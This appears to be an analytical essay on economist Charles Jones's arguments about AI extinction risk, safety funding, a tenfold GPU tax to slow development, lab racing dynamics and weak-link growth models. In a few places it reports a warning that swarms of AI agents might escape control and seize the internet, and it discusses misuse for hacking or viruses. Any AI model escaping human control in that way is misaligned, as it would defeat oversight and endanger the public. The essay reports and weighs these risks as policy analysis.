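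The *Times* piece suggested ways to spend the money, including salaries for top computer scientists, a lot of computing, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate binding treaties. It reported that most current funding goes to making AI systems act as people want, understanding how they reach decisions, and finding ways to keep control of them as they grow more powerful. Nobody in the coverage shows that these research programs could use a hundred times the money well. Trained researchers are scarce, and a field that grew that fast would waste a good deal. Jones's model doesn't account for a slow and wasteful start, because it assumes that the first dollars are always the most productive.

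Lashkari made the same point by contrasting AI safety with the Covid pandemic, when people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they hoped to prevent. He said it is much less clear what an investment in AI safety would involve. He put all AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP at the time, so Jones's proposed safety budget would have matched the country's entire spending on AI.

He also doubted that safety spending could be separated from the pace of AI development, since most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies build the technology. Wolfers took an audience question about whether AI could have the equivalent of an airbag, which protects people without making the car drive any worse. Some safety research may be like that. Gans thinks that, for superintelligent AI, the only method currently known is to slow progress dramatically, which he doesn't expect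 to happen.

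## Whether to slow AI development

Jones wants AI development to slow down and has suggested a tax to achieve that. His position is narrower than it may sound, because people use "pausing AI" to mean at least four different things.

A society could decide never to use advanced AI. In Jones's yearly model, that is the best choice when the risk is 2 percent a year, but he assumed that figure and has not proposed the choice as a policy. One lab could stop on its own while its competitors continued, or all the labs could slow down together under a monitored agreement. Governments could also make AI development expensive enough to slow it, whether or not the labs agree.

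Jones supports the joint agreement and the tax. He doesn't ask for a ban in the San Francisco talk, the Stanford articles or the podcast, and he doesn't urge any lab to stop alone, which by his account of the race between the labs would achieve little.

### Why the labs keep racing

Jones compares the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off. In San Francisco, he imagined the head of a lab who worries about safety and considers stopping. The leader reasons that five others would still be racing, so if AI is going to kill everyone, it will do so anyway. He also believes he is more careful than most people, and that if all goes well he will be "the most famous person in history." Every leader reasons the same way, so they all race, though they would all agree to slow down if they could coordinate.

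The leaders' reasoning has two flaws. They can't all be more careful than their rivals, and if each lab adds a danger of its own, one lab stopping alone lowers the total risk. If six labs each carry a separate 1 percent chance of catastrophe, one withdrawal lowers the total from about 6 percent to about 5. Stopping alone is futile only if the danger comes from reaching some level of ability that another lab will soon reach anyway, which seems to be what Jones has in mind.

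Jones also thinks the leaders of the AI labs would agree to slow down if they met in one room and each could verify that the others were slowing down too. He reasons that they founded their companies out of concern about safety. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, verification alone would change nothing, because a player prefers to race even when he is certain the others have stopped. The leaders Jones describes are closer to players in an assurance game, in which each wants to cooperate as long as the others do. If he is right about them, verification would be enough, unless fame and money would still tempt a lab to cheat, in which case somebody would also have to penalize racing.

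Some later statements fit his prediction. In June 2026, the Anthropic Institute wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic的AI效率失灵之忧* (2026). In September, Amodei called for a slowdown and warned that large groups of AI agents might escape control and seize the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. But such calls can't show whether a lab would keep to an agreement, because players in a true prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, which they all prefer to a race.

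### A tax of ten times the price

Jones proposed a big tax on the GPUs (specialized chips) used to train AI models, with the revenue going to safety research. He thought a 10 percent tax would probably do nothing, since the labs already pay so much for chips. "How about a 10X tax?" he asked, adding that he was just throwing out a number.

Taken literally, that would raise the cost of a $30,000 chip to $330,000, and a fixed budget would buy one-eleventh as many. Jones didn't say how much this would slow AI down, but his 2026 essay includes a figure that allows a rough estimate. He cites the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the effective computing power used to train AI models grows about tenfold a year, roughly fourfold from more and better chips and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. If that trend continued and the labs kept their budgets, the tax would set them back about a year. The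 delay would be longer if the tax scared off investors, and shorter if chipmakers cut their prices or the labs made do with the chips they already own.

The tax could easily pay for the safety budget Jones has in mind. It would raise $100 billion a year if companies spent $110 billion on chips, tax included. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) puts this year's investment by the largest data-center companies at around $800 billion, so even a steep fall in chip purchases could leave enough revenue.

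Jones talked mainly about Nvidia, but the tax would also have to cover the chips that Google designs for itself. The tax would also raise the cost of narrow medical AI, which Jones wants more of, unless the government exempted those projects or refunded part of it.

Jones admits that slowing down could delay cures. "I'd like to cure cancer sooner rather than later," he said, but he would also like to do it safely. In one scenario in his first paper, AI halves death rates, cutting the yearly chance of dying from 1 percent to half a percent. If AI could provide such cures right away, each year of delay would add half a percentage point to everyone's chance of dying. Leaving income aside, a one-year delay would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. Jones has not estimated how much a slowdown would lower it.

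There is also an economic case for slowing down, which holds even if AI poses no danger to anyone's life. Huxiu describes a 2022 paper by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, which Anthropic has cited in its policy work. Workers who lose their jobs to machines bear the costs early, while the economy gains later, and many can't borrow enough to get by in the meantime. In the paper's main case, the best policy slows automation so that it takes about 47 years instead of 20 to get halfway. This argument supports a tax on automation.

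### Would China slow down too?

Jones says that when he suggests slowing down, everyone answers that China would race ahead, get advanced AI first and take over the world. He calls this a valid concern but thinks the problem is solvable. Once the race is down to two parties, he argues, the situation resembles the nuclear standoff, and two parties can negotiate. In his view, China doesn't want to kill everyone either, so it could tax Huawei's chips while the US taxed Nvidia's. Outside experts with access to all the labs would check that both countries were charging the tax. Jones likes a chip tax partly because others can verify it.

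Verifying the tax would not be enough, though. A government could collect the money and quietly return it to its own labs, which would then train models as before. Jones's plan raises a similar difficulty because some of the revenue would buy computing power for safety research, which an inspector might struggle to distinguish from ordinary AI development. Counting the chips and monitoring what the labs do with them would be safer.

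The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than Jones's reply suggests. Later in his San Francisco talk, he said historians put the chance of a nuclear exchange during the Cuban Missile Crisis at one in three. Anyone who finds even a 1 percent risk of extinction too high should want AI to be handled much more safely than nuclear weapons have been.

His red-button argument is a bigger problem for the reply. Two governments can restrain the few organizations that can afford to train the most powerful models. But the bad-actor scenario depends on who can use a model, and Jones imagines eight billion people with access for $20 a month. Once a company has released a dangerous model, a treaty on chips does little to stop a terrorist from misusing it. The treaty would have to take effect before anyone trained or sold such a model, or give researchers time to make its safeguards much harder to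 break.

More organizations would also become able to build a model of a given ability. If algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips needed for such a model would fall enough in under three years to offset an elevenfold increase in their price, even if chips get no better. In the January 2026 Stanford article, Jones again suggested controlling AI through international agreements and institutions, as with nuclear weapons. But Gilson reports that Jones acknowledged the red-button problem might make containing AI harder than preventing nuclear war.

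### Weak links delay the benefits

Jones's recent work on growth affects both how much would be lost by waiting and how urgent the danger is. On the If/Then podcast, which McDowell wrote up, he described a chain with 20 links. If you make 17 of them infinitely strong, the other three still limit how much the chain can hold. He thinks much of the economy works this way. To sell an iPhone, Apple needs a design, chips, assembly, transport and shops, and a failure at any step can ruin the rest. AI may do some of these tasks extremely well, but the tasks that people still do slowly will hold back total output.

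His essay contains a simple model of this, with one group of tasks that is easy to automate and another that is hard. It can be written as

Y = 1 / (s/x + 1 − s)

where Y is GDP compared with today's, s is the easy tasks' current share of GDP, and x is their output compared with today's. If x becomes infinite, Y rises only to 1/(1 − s). In slides for a 2026 reunion at Stanford, Jones applied this to software, which makes up 2 percent of GDP. With infinite software, the US would be just 2 percent richer.

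Jones and his co-author Christopher Tonetti have also simulated how automation might proceed over the next century. New ideas make it possible to automate more tasks, and automation helps people find more ideas. They based the pace on history, including that of car making, farming and retail. In many of the simulations, growth eventually reaches 30 percent a year or more, but Jones said the change is so gradual that it doesn't really show up for "75 years, let's say."

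That figure is not a forecast. On the same podcast, Jones saw no reason why growth couldn't become significantly faster within 25 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) infers a much shorter delay from his essay. Some of the simulations are also faster. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard Jones speak at the Manifest conference, reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest one. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then because he expects automation to happen earlier.

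Whether to slow AI down depends heavily on the length of the delay. If waiting a year meant only going without infinite software for that year, the loss would be 2 percent of GDP, or about $1,700 per American. With a life valued at $10 million, the wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. If cures that halve death rates were ready, the required reduction would be half a percentage point, almost 30 times as large. Weak links therefore strengthen the case for slowing down, as long as they hold back medicine as well as GDP, though Jones has not made this argument.

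### Could the harm come first?

At first, the slow growth in the simulations reassured Jones. His children would have 20 or 30 years to adapt to a new job market, and he supposed that an AI able to build a dangerous virus would be just as far off. Then he realized that weak links affect benefits and harms differently, because the large benefits require automating nearly every link, while an attacker has to break only one. His examples were hacking the electricity grid and setting every balance at a bank to zero. He saw Mythos as a sign that AI could already do this kind of hacking. His worry had therefore grown over the past year, and he expected the next five years to be pivotal.

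Jones (2026) makes the same argument in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writing that weak links slow the benefits but "may actually speed up the risks." He describes his perspective as inherently speculative and says it will probably prove wrong in many ways.

His simple model supports the asymmetry. Infinite software would add 2 percent to GDP, while the loss of all software would reduce it to zero. But the damage would have to be nearly total, because losing half of all software would lower GDP by only about 2 percent in the model, and an attacker would have to destroy 98 percent of it to cut GDP in half. The attacker would also have to keep the software down while banks tried to restore their records from backups and engineers tried to restart the grid.

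Attacks have weak links too, and the virus in the bad-actor scenario requires several steps to succeed in a row. If a plan has six steps and each succeeds half the time, the plan works once in 64 attempts. An AI that made three of the steps certain would raise the chance of success to one in eight. That is a frightening improvement, but the attacker could still fail at any of the other three steps, and defenders would need to block only one of them. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices a set of core tasks in a real laboratory and found that help from mid-2025 AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed the tasks.

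Jones's argument is stronger for hacking, where an AI can carry out most or all of the steps on a computer. But a cyberattack is much less likely than a virus to kill everyone, so his argument is a good reason to protect banks and power grids now but a weaker reason to raise an estimate of extinction risk. A chip tax also wouldn't remove the danger he sees in Mythos, because Anthropic has already trained it. Limits on access and better-defended computer systems would help more.

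It is hard to check whether Jones is more nervous about catastrophe than the average economist. The Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, took up AI risk in a September 2026 column, after current and former Anthropic employees had said publicly that AI might wipe out humanity. But the column soon turns to how worrying overvalued shares and the scale of AI investment are. Economists' answers to that question wouldn't show how many of them fear extinction, so Jones's comparison remains his own impression.

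### What he has said since joining Anthropic

Jones has made no known public statement on slowing AI since he joined the company on June 30, 2026, although the subject was widely debated that September and the company's chief executive took part. SIEPR's announcement of his Federal Reserve role mentions his research on catastrophe but no view on a slowdown.

He did co-write a paper that month, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three scenarios for what AI might do to the US economy by 2030 and attaches no probabilities to them. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year, far sooner than in the simulations Jones described on the podcast. Even in that scenario, weak links keep faster research from adding much to growth, because researchers still depend on physical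 work that AI doesn't speed up.

The paper's first caveat is that it leaves out catastrophic risks, which it says could be important in any of the scenarios. Gizmodo mocked the omission in *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030*, and contrasted it with a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, that put the chance of AI killing all humans over the next decade at more than 10 percent. Spread evenly, 10 percent over ten years is about 1 percent a year, the figure Jones made up for his yearly model in 2023.

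Leaving extinction out of a model of wages and unemployment is reasonable, and the paper openly acknowledges the omission. But the paper can't show whether Jones still favors a chip tax. His most recent known comments supporting one are in the January 2026 Stanford article, five months before he joined Anthropic.
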